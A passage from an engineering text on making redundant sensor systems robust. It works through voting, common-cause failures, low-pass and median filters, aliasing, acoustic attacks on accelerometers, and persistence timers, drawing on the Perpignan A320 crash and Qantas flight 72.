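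Some redundant sensors measure different quantities. An outlet flow meter reading of 5 L/s implies a level of 1.0 m, so a converted flow reading can replace a level reading. The conversion depends on a correct model of the tank. If debris narrows the outlet, the flow falls, and the converted reading is too low even though the meter works correctly.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the limits of this approach. They asked whether a calculation can recover a plant's true state (the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed) from all the sensor readings over a period. They assumed that the state follows a known linear rule and that an attacker controls a fixed but unknown group of sensors and can make them show anything.

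Their condition uses a simple idea. Take any two different states the plant could be in, and count the sensors whose readings would differ between them at some point in the period. It is possible to correct q false sensors if and only if that count is more than 2q for every pair of states. In symbols, with z for the difference between the states, A for the rule that moves the state forward one step and C for the rule that turns a state into readings:

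|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z other than zero

Here "supp" lists the sensors with a non-zero entry, the bars count them, and T is the number of time steps.

To see why 2q is the limit, suppose only 2q sensors could distinguish state 1 from state 2. While the plant was in state 1, the attacker could make q of them give the readings for state 2. The readings would then match those from a plant in state 2 with the other q sensors corrupted, and no calculation could separate the two cases. More than 2q of the p sensors must therefore be able to distinguish the states, so the state is recoverable only if fewer than half the sensors are false. Three or four sensors allow for one false sensor and five allow for two, as in mid-value selection.

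To correct false sensors, a system needs fewer than half of its sensors to be false, but that isn't always enough. A delivery vehicle might have one satellite-navigation receiver and two speed sensors. If it were 100 m further along the road at the same speed, only the receiver's reading would differ, so the count is 1. The vehicle cannot correct even one false sensor if that sensor could be the receiver, because a false position looks just like a true one. Adding two more position sensors raises the count to 3, which lets the vehicle correct only one false sensor out of five.

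Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all combinations of plant and sensors reach the maximum, meaning that if someone picked the numbers in A and C at random, the chance of a worse result would be zero. Engineers do not pick these numbers at random, however. For example, the number for a speed sensor's response to position is exactly zero. A designer should therefore count the useful sensors for each quantity instead of relying on the general result.

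The calculation is also much more complex than taking a middle value. The most capable method searches for the smallest group of false sensors that could explain the readings, and this search can become impractical for a large system. Checking how many false sensors a given plant can tolerate may mean testing every subset, which is 32 cases for five sensors and about a billion for thirty. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the unexplained errors, but it works only under a stricter condition. All their guarantees assume that the model is correct and that good sensors have no error. When half or more of the sensors may be false, recovering the state takes further assumptions about the attack or the plant.

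### When channels fail together

Every guarantee so far holds only if the number of channels giving false readings at once stays within a limit. In a common-cause failure, which is the main way redundant sensors fail, a single event makes enough channels false to exceed that limit.

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack vanes, small fins on the fuselage that turn to line up with the airflow. *Hands across the sea*, by the French air-accident investigators David and Sartorius (2011), recounts that workers had rinsed dust from the fuselage three days earlier without covering the vanes. Water got inside two of them and froze during the cruise.

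Albright (2016) reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report. Vanes 1 and 2 stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and stayed there. Vane 3 was still working. The monitoring system gave no warning because the first two vanes had stopped at nearly the same time and angle. If each vane froze independently once in, say, 100,000 flying hours, the chance of a particular second vane freezing within two minutes of the first would be about one in three million, but a careless rinse made it likely.

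The crew then checked the protection that stops the aircraft from flying too slowly and stalling. The manufacturer's programme specifies 14,000 ft for this check, but they began it at about 4,000 ft. They reduced power and waited for the protection to act, but it didn't, because it relied on the frozen vanes, which still showed the small angle of level cruise. The speed fell to 99 knots before the stall warning sounded, probably triggered by vane 3. The crew added power, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully nose-up, and they lost control. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* confirms that the aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning and that all seven people on board died.

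The frozen vanes were only one cause, along with an improvised check, too little height to recover easily, and the failure to use the manual trim wheel. But mid-value selection would not have kept the protection working. With the frozen vanes reading 3.8 and 4.2 degrees, the middle value is 4.2 whenever vane 3 reads higher, however close the aircraft is to a stall.

A different kind of measurement did reveal the problem. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Ice in the vanes affected only the first calculation, so the two results no longer matched. A cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

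In 2014 two vanes froze on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain, and this time the protection acted when it should not have. The vanes stuck at 4.5 degrees during the climb. The angle that triggers the protection falls as an aircraft flies faster, and when it reached 4.2 degrees the system pushed the nose down. Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 171411* explains that the flight computer was programmed to treat two similar values as correct, so it discarded the reading from the one vane that worked. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the crew could keep the aircraft level by holding the control stick two-thirds of the way back. They regained normal control after switching off one of the units that supplied the false readings, which disabled the protection.

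The same fault prevented a needed action at Perpignan and triggered an unneeded one near Pamplona. Regulators addressed the cause of the fault as well as the voting. *Navigation*, a directive from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), required airlines to replace sensors on the A320 family. A US Department of Transportation rule required new flight computers on some of these aircraft, with monitoring that better detects blocked vanes, including several at once.

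Adding more vanes of the same type would not have solved the problem. The US Department of Transportation also published a directive for the larger A330 and A340 after all the angle-of-attack sensors on one aircraft became blocked during a climb. EASA now has a research project with Airbus and the Dutch university TU Delft on how to detect when several sensors fail together and agree with one another. The project is looking at comparing sensor readings with estimates calculated from the aircraft's other measurements, the kind of comparison that produced the weight message at Perpignan.

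### What a common cause does to the numbers

A short calculation shows how much a common cause of failure can reduce the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a high-level channel on the tank has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours. A dangerous failure keeps the channel silent when the water is too high, and an undetected failure is one that only a test would reveal. A technician tests all the channels once a year (every 8,760 hours) and repairs any that have failed.

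Write λ for the failure rate and T for the time between tests. A failure can happen at any point in the year, so on average it lasts half a year before the test finds it. The chance that a single channel is out of action when the water rises is

λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

or about one in 230.

For two-out-of-three voting, at least two channels must have failed. At time t after a test, the chance of that is about 3(λt)², since there are three possible pairs. Averaged over the year, this comes to

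(λT)² = 0.00876² = 0.00008

or one in 13,000. It would be a mistake to take the average for one channel, square it and multiply by three. That gives 0.00006, which is too low, because all three channels are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test.

This result assumes that the channels fail independently. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous failures have a common cause and disable all three channels. The voting does nothing for these, so they behave like the failures of a single channel:

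0.05 × λT/2 = 0.0002

The total is about 0.0003, or one in 3,400. Redundancy has made the tank about 15 times safer than it was with a single channel, compared with 57 times in the calculation that assumed independent failures. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from common causes.

A fourth channel barely changes this. With two-out-of-four voting, three channels would have to fail independently, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. But the 0.0002 from common causes remains, so the total falls only from about 0.0003 to 0.0002. The designer would do better to reduce the 5% by using separate lines, different kinds of sensor and different people to maintain them. Reducing it to 1% lowers the total for three channels to about 0.00012.

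Staggering the test dates also helps and costs very little. If the technician tests a different channel every four months, each channel still gets its yearly test, but a failure that has disabled all three is found within four months. On average it lasts two months instead of six, and the common-cause part falls from 0.0002 to 0.00007. This works only if the technician who finds one dead channel checks the other two straight away. Staggering the tests also avoids the Perpignan pattern, in which one job on one day can damage several channels.

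The 5% share is an assumption, and it is much harder to measure than a failure rate because common-cause failures are rare and their causes vary. For an attacker who can reach every channel, the share is in effect 100%. Mid-value selection therefore covers the tank's entry for random faults but not the entries where all level channels give false readings together.

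## Filter and damp the measured signal

Voting compares several channels at one moment, so it fails when interference affects them all at once. A filter compares readings from one channel over time, so it can shrink a brief false reading even if every channel shows it. This works on the tank because the water level changes slowly. With the valve fully open, the level cannot rise faster than 6 mm/s, so a jump of a metre in half a second must be false.

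### The low-pass filter

A transmitter converts a sensor's measurement into a standard signal, and most modern transmitters have an adjustable damping setting. *Transmitter Damping Adjustments*, a textbook chapter, explains that this setting is a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. A resistor and a capacitor are enough to build one. Transmitters that run on compressed air get the same effect from extra volume in the signal line.

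The output y moves towards the input x at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

τ dy/dt = x − y

The time constant τ, in seconds, equals the resistance times the capacitance. Like the tank's level, the output covers 63% of the gap within one time constant of a lasting jump in the input, and 95% within three. The instrument maker Yokogawa also uses the 63% mark to give the response time of its pressure transmitters, but includes the dead time, a short wait before the output starts to move.

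Suppose a spike raises the reading by A for d seconds. The error in the output starts at zero and climbs towards A, so after t seconds it is A(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It peaks when the spike ends:

peak error = A(1 − e^(−d/τ))

A 1 m spike lasting 0.5 s, passed through a filter with τ = 5 s, leaves an error of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095 m. The error then decays with the same time constant, falling to about 0.035 m after another 5 s.

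Repeated spikes add up because the error from one has not faded when the next arrives. If the same half-second spike recurs every second, the peak error climbs to about 0.52 m. A 5 s filter barely reduces longer artefacts, such as the 60 s interference included in the tank's specification. Limiting a 1 m error of that length to 0.1 m would take a filter time constant of 569 s, which is longer than the tank's own 400 s.

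### The largest error a filter can pass

The spike formula covers one shape of artefact, and a bound has to cover every shape. To get one, write g(t) for the filter's impulse response, meaning its output t seconds after a very short kick of unit size. Any input error is a string of such kicks, and the output error adds up what remains of each. The total is largest when every kick has the greatest allowed size and pushes the output the same way, so

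peak output error ≤ peak input error × ∫ |g(t)| dt

Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, give the version for sampled signals, where a sum called the l1 norm replaces the integral. They distinguish this peak gain from the root-mean-square gain, which measures a kind of average size. The designer needs the peak gain because a tank overflows when its level is highest. The same calculation works for a whole control loop if the loop is linear and its behaviour doesn't change over time. The encyclopedia entry *L1 Optimal Control* describes how to design a controller that minimises the loop's peak error.

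For the low-pass filter, g(t) = (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). This function is never negative and its integral is 1, so the output error cannot exceed the largest input error. If the artefact lasts at most d seconds, the integral covers at most d seconds, and the output error is at most A(1 − e^(−d/τ)), the same as for the flat-topped spike. The flat-topped spike is therefore the worst artefact of its height and length.

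Some filters cut off fast changes more sharply but overshoot. For a second-order filter that overshoots by 53% after a sudden step, the integral of the absolute impulse response is about 3.2, so false readings that swing 10 cm either side of the true value in time with the filter's ringing could produce an error of 32 cm.

No filter of this type protects against a lasting offset, because a useful filter must pass a steady true level unchanged and therefore also passes a steady false one. If a reading becomes 0.3 m too low and stays there, the filtered output is 0.29 m too low after 15 s and then approaches the full error. A different time constant only changes how soon this happens.

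### Medians over time and limits on change

A median filter outputs the middle value of the last few samples from one channel. With five samples, it tolerates two bad ones but not three, just as the median of five channels tolerates two bad channels. If the samples come one second apart, a spike shorter than two seconds can corrupt at most two of them.

Another method limits how fast the filtered reading may change. For the tank, a limit of 6 mm/s never delays a true reading while the inlet valve is the only source of water. A half-second spike of any height can move the output by only 3 mm. But the output also recovers at 6 mm/s, so the error lasts longer than the spike.

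A stricter version discards any reading that jumps too far from the last accepted value and keeps that value instead. If someone refills the tank quickly, the level may move so far from the accepted value that the filter rejects every correct reading afterwards. The filter therefore needs a rule for accepting a new value, but a false reading that lasts long enough can also satisfy that rule.

The table compares the three methods on the tank. The low-pass filter has τ = 5 s, the median uses five samples taken one second apart, and the change limit is 6 mm/s.

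| Artefact | Error after low-pass filter | Error after median | Error after change limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m spike for 0.5 s | 0.095 m | None | 3 mm |
| 1 m burst for 3 s | 0.45 m | Up to 1 m | 18 mm |
| 1 m burst for 60 s | 1 m | 1 m | 0.36 m |
| Random noise, independent at each sample | About a third remains | About half remains | At most 6 mm of movement per second |
| Lasting 0.3 m offset | 95% passes within 15 s | All passes within 3 s | All passes within 50 s |
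| Drift of 1 mm an hour | All passes | All passes | All passes |

A frozen or lost signal behaves like an offset once the true level moves away from the reading, and all three methods let it through. The median is best at removing isolated spikes, but the low-pass filter is better at smoothing noise, so designers can use both, with the median first. If the low-pass filter comes first, it spreads each spike over several seconds, leaving part of the error in too many samples for the median to remove it.

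### What a late reading costs

Every low-pass filter delays true changes. If the water rises steadily at r metres per second, x = rt, and once the filter has settled the output is

y = r(t − τ)

When the level rises at a steady rate r, the filter reports it τ seconds late. Substituting this delayed reading into the filter's equation confirms the delay, since both sides equal rτ. At 3.5 mm/s, the fastest the tank can fill from 1.0 m, a 5 s filter reads 17.5 mm low. Delays from successive lags add together. Emerson, another instrument maker, warns that a device containing two lags can look like it has only one in a simple test.

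The filter's lag reduces the time the tank's high-level protection has to respond. After ten years of ageing, the equipment has about 32 s to spare, so a 5 s filter fits easily, but a 40 s filter could let the tank overflow.

Two American cases show the harm from too little filtering and from too much. In the first, described in a US nuclear regulator's meeting record (NRC, 1988), the Hope Creek and Nine Mile Point 2 reactors had false shutdowns. Pressure pulses of 3 to 20 Hz in the sensing lines reached water-level transmitters, which responded within 60 milliseconds and passed the pulses on as changes in level. The plants added capacitors that slowed the response to about 300 milliseconds. If those response times are treated as time constants, the share of a pulse's amplitude that gets through falls from 66% to 17% at 3 Hz, and from 13% to 3% at 20 Hz.

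In 1991, seven of the eight sensors meant to detect a pipe break at an Oyster Creek cooling condenser responded too slowly, and the operator began shutting the plant down (NRC, 1992). Snubbers, porous steel inserts that smooth out pressure swings in a sensing line, caused the delay. A response test at the instrument misses this delay because the snubber sits upstream. Dirt can also collect in a snubber and slow the response further, so the test has to include the whole line.

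Factory damping settings cause similar trouble. Control Global's *What is the Best Transmitter Damping or Signal Filter Setting?* (2012) quotes an engineer who twice found major equipment malfunctioning because its pressure transmitters were still set to the default damping of 2 s. In one case, a standby oil pump started too late. Control Global's *Measurement Attenuation and Deception Tips* (2014) describes a plant where an engineer had to reduce the default damping from 1.2 s to 0.2 s to stop a compressor from tripping. A compressor shut down again whenever the weekend or night shift installed a replacement transmitter.

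### How lag makes a loop oscillate

Lag is more dangerous inside a feedback loop, where the controller acts on the late reading. For a level that swings up and down at ω radians per second, the filter shrinks the swing by a factor of √(1 + (ωτ)²) and delays it by an angle, the phase lag:

phase lag = arctan(ωτ)

At 0.1 rad/s, or one cycle every 63 s, a filter with τ = 5 s adds a phase lag of arctan(0.5), about 27 degrees of the 360-degree cycle.

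Feedback pushes against an error. If the total lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the error. If the loop also returns the swing at full size or larger, the oscillation continues or grows. The safety margin, called the phase margin, is the number of degrees by which the lag falls short of 180 at the frequency where the loop returns a swing at exactly its original size. Designers commonly want 30 to 60 degrees.

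Suppose the tank's controller has K = 200 and L = 2, so that it opens the valve by 2 L/s for every centimetre of shortfall and by more if the shortfall persists. The valve acts 8 s late. The phase margin depends on the filter as follows:

| Time constant of the filter | Phase margin |
|---|---|
| No filter | 40° |
| 5 s | 19° |
| 20 s | 3° |
| 60 s | −6°: the oscillation grows |

With the 60 s filter, the swings grow until the valve is moving between its stops. The display understates them because the filtered reading shows only about 40% of the real swing near the frequency where the oscillation starts.

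Filtering can also hide surge in a compressor, where the flow repeatedly collapses and recovers, usually every one to two seconds. Each cycle can damage seals and the rotor. Control Global's 2014 article warns that a time constant of 1.7 s hides surge. By the formula above, only 9 to 18% of the swing would remain visible. The article also describes an engineer who had plotted only the filtered signal, and whose company nearly stopped him from presenting his very heavy filter at a conference because it considered the idea a trade secret.

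Advice on settings therefore favours light damping. *Transmitter Damping Adjustments* recommends as little as good control allows, and Rosemount's *Reference Manual* (2008) for one of its pressure transmitters recommends the shortest possible time constant. One of the two Control Global articles limits the filter time to 10% of the controller's reset time, which is K/L in the tank's formula, and the other limits it to 5%. The tank's reset time is 100 s, so a 5 s filter just meets the stricter rule, but it still halves the phase margin, so the effect on the margin needs to be calculated even when a filter meets the rule.

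### Why the filter must come before the converter

Digital controllers sample a signal at intervals, using an analogue-to-digital converter. Interference that changes faster than the converter can follow shows up in the samples as a false, slower signal, an effect called aliasing.

Take interference at 1,010 Hz and a converter that samples 1,000 times a second. Between one sample and the next, the interference completes 1.01 cycles. The full cycle leaves no trace, so the samples advance by only a hundredth of a cycle each time and trace out a 10 Hz wave. For sample number k:

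cos(2π × 1010 × k/1000) = cos(2πk + 2π × 10 × k/1000) = cos(2π × 10 × k/1000)

A 5 s software filter would still shrink this 10 Hz wave by a factor of about 300. But interference at 1,000.01 Hz becomes a 0.01 Hz wave, and the same filter passes 95% of it. At exactly 1,000 Hz, every sample falls at the same point in the interference's cycle, which produces a constant offset. No software filter can separate that offset from a real change in level.

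An analogue filter ahead of the converter prevents this by weakening the interference while its frequency is still high. The filter's cutoff frequency, 1/(2πτ), is the frequency at which its output drops to about 71% of the input. The usual requirement is a cutoff below half the sampling rate, but that is not strict enough for a simple filter. A resistor and capacitor with a cutoff of 500 Hz still pass 44% of the interference at 1,010 Hz, compared with 1% for a cutoff of 10 Hz.

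### Sound and accelerometers

The clearest evidence that manufacturers of commercial sensors neglect this comes from accelerometers, which measure acceleration through the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can shake it. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 models from five manufacturers by playing loud sound from a speaker 10 cm away. In 15 models, the sound produced fluctuating false readings, which the team could often steady and shape for a short time. In 13, it produced a steady false reading that the team could control for as long as the sound lasted. Only three models, all intended for cars, showed neither effect.

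The fluctuating readings came from filters that let some of the resonance through to the converter, where it aliased. The steady readings came from the amplifier ahead of the filter. When the shaking exceeded the amplifier's range, it clipped the peaks unevenly, which added a constant offset to the signal. A low-pass filter passes a constant offset in full, so even a well-designed one could not remove it.

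Trippel and colleagues recommended a better filter before the converter, together with an amplifier that tolerates larger signals or has its own filter in front, but they did not test these changes. What they tested, on two analogue accelerometers, were two ways of timing the samples:

- Randomised sampling adds a random delay to each sample, so the interference no longer lines up with the sampling and averages out over several samples.
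- Out-of-phase sampling takes two samples half a resonance cycle apart and averages them. The interference has opposite signs in the two and cancels, while the true acceleration barely changes in between.

Both greatly reduced the false signal, but averaging brings back some delay, and the cancellation weakens as the sound moves away from the expected frequency. Sound 5% away leaves about 8% of the error, and sound 50% away leaves 71%. One of the two sensors tested resonated over a range that wide. Neither method removes an offset created in the amplifier. Only four of the 17 affected models were free of that fault, so attackers could still exploit the other 13 after an update to the sampling software.

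Sound had modest effects in demonstrations on finished products. It made a fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes while nobody was walking, and a music file played on a phone steered a toy car by acting on the phone's own accelerometer.

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a later review, cites research suggesting that low-pass filters are ineffective against sound. That agrees with the WALNUT results for filters placed after an overloaded amplifier, but it doesn't settle whether a filter in front of the amplifier would work. The review also notes that attackers often controlled the readings for only one or two seconds, and for at most 30, because the sensors' sampling rates drift.

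*Siren Song* (2025) reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in virtual-reality and augmented-reality headsets. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the gyroscopes that steady a drone's camera. It notes that commercial motion sensors rarely sample above 1,000 Hz, so resonant sound still aliases into apparent slow movement, and it describes a way to make the effect more robust to sampling drift. The short duration of the early attacks is therefore a poor basis for a time limit in a specification.

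### Settings for the tank

Each level channel can use a small analogue filter with τ = 0.05 s, followed by a converter taking 100 samples a second. The median is then taken over the last four seconds, or 401 samples, and tolerates spikes of nearly two seconds. Keeping only one sample a second would bring aliasing back, because a 1 Hz disturbance would look constant. Finally, a 5 s low-pass filter smooths the noise.

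Together these stages delay the measurement of a steady rise by about 7 s. With the controller's original settings, the phase margin would fall to roughly 8 degrees, too little for a real plant whose valve may slow with age. Halving both K and L brings the margin back to about 39 degrees. The controller then responds half as strongly to real disturbances, so a sudden change in demand moves the water level further from 1.0 m before the valve compensates.

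## Delay the response until a reading has persisted

A timer can block a brief false reading completely, whereas a low-pass filter lets a little of every spike through. The timer works by preventing any response until the reading has lasted a set time. Designers use timers to delay acting on an alarm, to hold the last good value while a channel is in doubt, and to latch a channel out, which means ignoring it until somebody resets it. The Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 used timers in all three ways, but brief false readings from one unit still made it pitch nose-down twice.

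### Waiting, holding and latching

A persistence delay sits between a yes-or-no signal and the action it calls for. On the tank's high-level switch it works like this:

1. When the water reaches the switch, a timer starts.
2. If the signal stops before the set time, the timer returns to zero.
3. If the signal lasts for the set time, the inlet valve closes.

A controller cannot simply wait in this way, because it needs a level reading at every moment. It can use a hold instead:

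1. Compare each new reading with the last good one, or with the other channels.
2. If the difference is too large, keep using the last good value and start a timer.
3. When the timer ends, choose what to use next.

The third step needs the most care. The controller could accept the channel's current reading, check it again, switch to another channel or shut the plant down.

Once a channel has disagreed with the others for a set time, a latch makes the voter ignore it until a technician resets it, even if its reading returns to normal. Protection systems also latch their own actions. If the tank's inlet reopened as soon as the water fell below the high-level switch, a controller with a frozen reading would repeatedly fill the tank to the switch.

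### How long to wait

A persistence delay has to outlast the artefact and still leave time to act:

longest artefact < delay < time from trip to harm − time to detect − time to act

With the tank's switch at 1.4 m and mounted 2 cm too high, the water takes 134 s to rise from the switch to the rim. After ten years of ageing, the float needs 10 s of that and the valve 70 s, which leaves about 53 s for the delay. If ripples from the inlet can lift the float for up to 5 s, any delay between 5 and 53 s would work, but a short one is better because the water keeps rising during the wait. From 1.0 m upwards it rises at no more than 3.5 mm/s, so with the valve fully open the level goes up by at most 35 mm during a 10 s wait, compared with 70 mm during the 20 s wait assumed earlier. Cutting the wait to 10 s gives the aged equipment about 43 s to spare instead of 32 s.

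Sometimes no delay can outlast the interference and still stay within the time limit. The tank's specification includes interference that lasts 60 s on the level channels. If it could also reach the high-level switch, the delay would have to exceed 60 s, but the limit is 53 s. Lowering the switch to 1.35 m would allow a 62 s delay, with about 5 s to spare after ten years. It would also put the switch closer to the normal water level, so a faster valve may be the better choice. If an attacker can sustain the false signal, a delay only postpones the false trip.

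The right delay also depends on how much harm a spurious trip does. A false trip of the low-level switch only turns the heater off for a while, so that switch needs little delay. If it trips at 0.25 m with the inlet shut, and outflow is proportional to the square root of the level, the water takes 42 s to fall to the heater, so a 5 s delay leaves plenty of time.

The maximum length of a hold depends on how far the plant can move while the controller has no fresh reading. Suppose the controller freezes the valve for 65 s whenever the reading jumps, to outlast a 60 s burst. In normal operation, the valve is passing 5 L/s and the level barely changes. In the worst case, the valve is already fully open when the hold begins at 1.0 m, and the water reaches about 1.2 m. That is no better than the worst case without a hold, but still below the high-level switch.

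The controller has to freeze the valve as well as the reading. If it froze the reading at 2 cm below the target but not the valve, it would keep adding up the shortfall. With the halved settings from the filter calculation, it would open the valve by a further 1.2 L/s every minute.

The 65 s hold also depends on the specification's guarantee of 60 s of true readings after each burst. If a second burst began 2 s after the first ended, it would still be present when the hold expired, and a controller that accepted the reading then would open the valve.

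### How the A330 checked its angle of attack

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which turn raw sensor signals into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. They send these values to three primary flight control computers. One angle-of-attack vane is on the left of the fuselage and feeds unit 1. The other two are close together on the right and feed units 2 and 3.

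For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values. Airbus avoided this for the angle of attack because both right-hand vanes can be wrong together when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, and they would outvote the left one. The computers used the average of units 1 and 2 instead, and limited how fast it could change. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on the accident, they checked the values as follows:

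1. Twenty-five times a second, they compared each of the three angles with the middle one.
2. If the angle from unit 1 or 2 was too far from the middle, they used the last good average for 1.2 s.
3. If any angle stayed too far from the middle for more than 1 s, they latched out that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The other two units then supplied the average.
4. At the end of the 1.2 s, they took the current average without comparing the three angles and without limiting the change. They then returned to normal operation.

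The hold handles any single false reading. If the reading lasts longer than 1 s, the computers latch out the unit before the hold ends. If it is shorter, it ends before the hold does. But two short spikes can defeat both timers. The first starts the hold but ends too soon to trigger the latch. If the second is present when the hold ends, 1.2 s after the first began, the computers accept it.

The computers accepted an unchecked value in the last step because Airbus considered 1.2 s the longest time the aircraft could use an old angle during a rapid manoeuvre. They therefore had to take a fresh value before they could start another hold, and this let a false reading through.

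Airbus later ran simulations to find a pattern of spikes that would reproduce the recorded elevator movements. The table shows the pattern for the first pitch-down, with unit 2 reading 2.3° throughout.

| Time since the first spike began | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, from a second spike | 26° |
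| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 the aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 ft with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending false values among the true ones. It had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that the unit sent altitude data labelled as angle of attack. The unit marked the false values as valid.

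The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew began to receive stall and overspeed warnings. The captain flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display because his own speed and altitude readings were fluctuating.

At 12:42:27 the computers accepted a spike and moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. Of this, 4° came from the stall protection and 6° from a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. A larger spike, of about 58°, would have done less harm because it would have raised the average above 30°, and the computers would then have switched off the stall protection.

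The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and for about 1.8 s the captain's sidestick had no effect on it. The false reading lasted only about 0.4 s after the hold ended. The computers had applied no limit to the jump to 26°, but they prolonged the error by limiting the return to the true angle.

The aircraft lost 690 ft in 23 s, and the pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

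A second, milder pitch-down followed at 12:45:08, and the aircraft lost 400 ft. The simulation reproduced this pitch-down only with at least four spikes and two holds. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

Redundant computers did not help. Each primary computer had two halves that checked each other's results. A different team had written the software for each half, but both worked from the same specification, so both halves of every computer had the same flaw. The halves disagreed only because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, and the aircraft was already pitching down by the time they detected the difference.

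### What 28 million flight hours show

The ATSB found no other pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That met the certification requirement for a failure of this severity. But such pitch-downs were rare mainly because the units rarely failed in this way, with three known failures in 128 million hours of operation. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes without a pitch-down. In December 2008 a unit on another Qantas A330 developed the fault, and the crew switched off its air data. One of the three known failures therefore led to a pitch-down. Three failures are too few to estimate a rate, but they give no reason to think the computers could handle this fault reliably.

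Airbus added the 1.2 s hold as a late correction when it redesigned the checks after a test flight in December 1991. On that flight, both right-hand vanes were briefly wrong, and the computers latched out the left one, which was correct. Airbus's engineers knew that vanes could produce spikes, but they had seen only a very small number on any one flight. The unit manufacturer did not include repeated spikes in its analysis of possible failures. In its own safety assessment, Airbus identified a false pitch-down as a hazard, but the only cause it found was two units failing together.

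The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying every kind of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially during switches between modes. It considered that effort easier to justify for a small change to a critical function than for a whole system.

### Remedies for repeated spikes

The A330's timers restarted with each new spike and kept no record of earlier ones. The flight recorder stored only one in every 16 angle values from unit 1, yet it captured 29 spikes of 50.6° in about 12 minutes. Earlier spikes did not make the computers reject later ones any sooner. A timer of any length can fail this way if it keeps no history, because repeated artefacts can each stay within its limit.

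Latching the channel out at the first spike removes this weakness. On flight 72, it would have removed unit 1 nearly two minutes before the first pitch-down. But harmless spikes also put good channels out of service. Suppose each of the tank's three level channels has one harmless spike a month, at random, and a technician resets the latches once a week. Each channel would be out of service about 11% of the time, and at least two would be out at the same time about 4% of the time.

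Counting rejections before latching out a channel makes it much less likely that harmless spikes will remove it. If the limit is three spikes within an hour, harmless spikes averaging one a month would latch the channel out about once in 85,000 years. The recorded spikes on flight 72 averaged about one every 25 s, so such a counter would probably have removed unit 1 before the first pitch-down. It could not have guaranteed this, because two spikes are enough to defeat the hold. A counter can also remove every channel if interference affects them all. If bursts came every two minutes, as the tank's specification allows, all three level channels would latch out just over four minutes after the first burst.

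Voting before holding would have stopped even the first pair of spikes. With 50.6° from unit 1 and about 2.3° from the other two, the middle value is about 2.3°, so no hold is needed and no channel goes out of service. On the A330, however, voting would have made the angle less reliable in sideways flight, which was Airbus's original concern. Voting also needs three working channels. Airbus reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found further weaknesses against repeated spikes, but these mattered only when one of the three units was already unavailable.

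Another option is to keep the hold and compare the three angles when it ends. This would have caught the second spike. The computers could then have taken the angle from units 2 and 3 instead of extending the hold, which would have meant flying on an old value for too long.

Airbus removed the hold. The ATSB reports that the new software also monitors each angle for oscillation and latches out the unit if it finds a problem, so repeated spikes can now lead it to exclude a unit. Qantas's A330s had the interim version by November 2009.

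Until then, crews had to do the latching by hand. A bulletin issued eight days after the accident told them to switch off a faulty unit. When the fault returned that December, the crew followed the procedure, but the unit kept sending data from its motion sensors. A latch has to cut off everything the faulty unit sends, so Airbus revised the procedure in January 2009 to stop that data as well.

Other checks could also have helped, such as limits on how fast each angle may change and a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB cautioned that designers have to weigh such checks against the errors and complexity they can add. Mike Walker, who led the investigation, told Flight Safety Australia that computers have made flying safer but that a more complex design can increase the risk. The 1.2 s hold, for example, was part of a fix for one fault and created another.

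### When the alarm is real

Every persistence delay also postpones the response to a real danger. Below 500 ft, the A330's stall protection acted only after a high angle of attack had lasted 2 s. The computers locked out a unit after 1 s of continuous error, so the ATSB concluded that spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection that close to the ground. But the protection would also have waited 2 s before responding to a real stall. Above 500 ft, it acted at once, so spikes could trigger it.

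If the delay timer resets whenever the signal drops, brief interruptions can delay a true alarm indefinitely. Suppose the tank's high-level switch has a 10 s delay and a loose contact that breaks the signal for 1 s after every 8 s. The timer never reaches 10 s, so the inlet stays open while the water rises to the rim. A counter that adds one for each second of signal and subtracts one for each second without it would reach ten after 12 s. But it would also add up false signals, so bursts of 8 s with 5 s gaps would trip it after 20 s, whereas the resetting timer would not trip.

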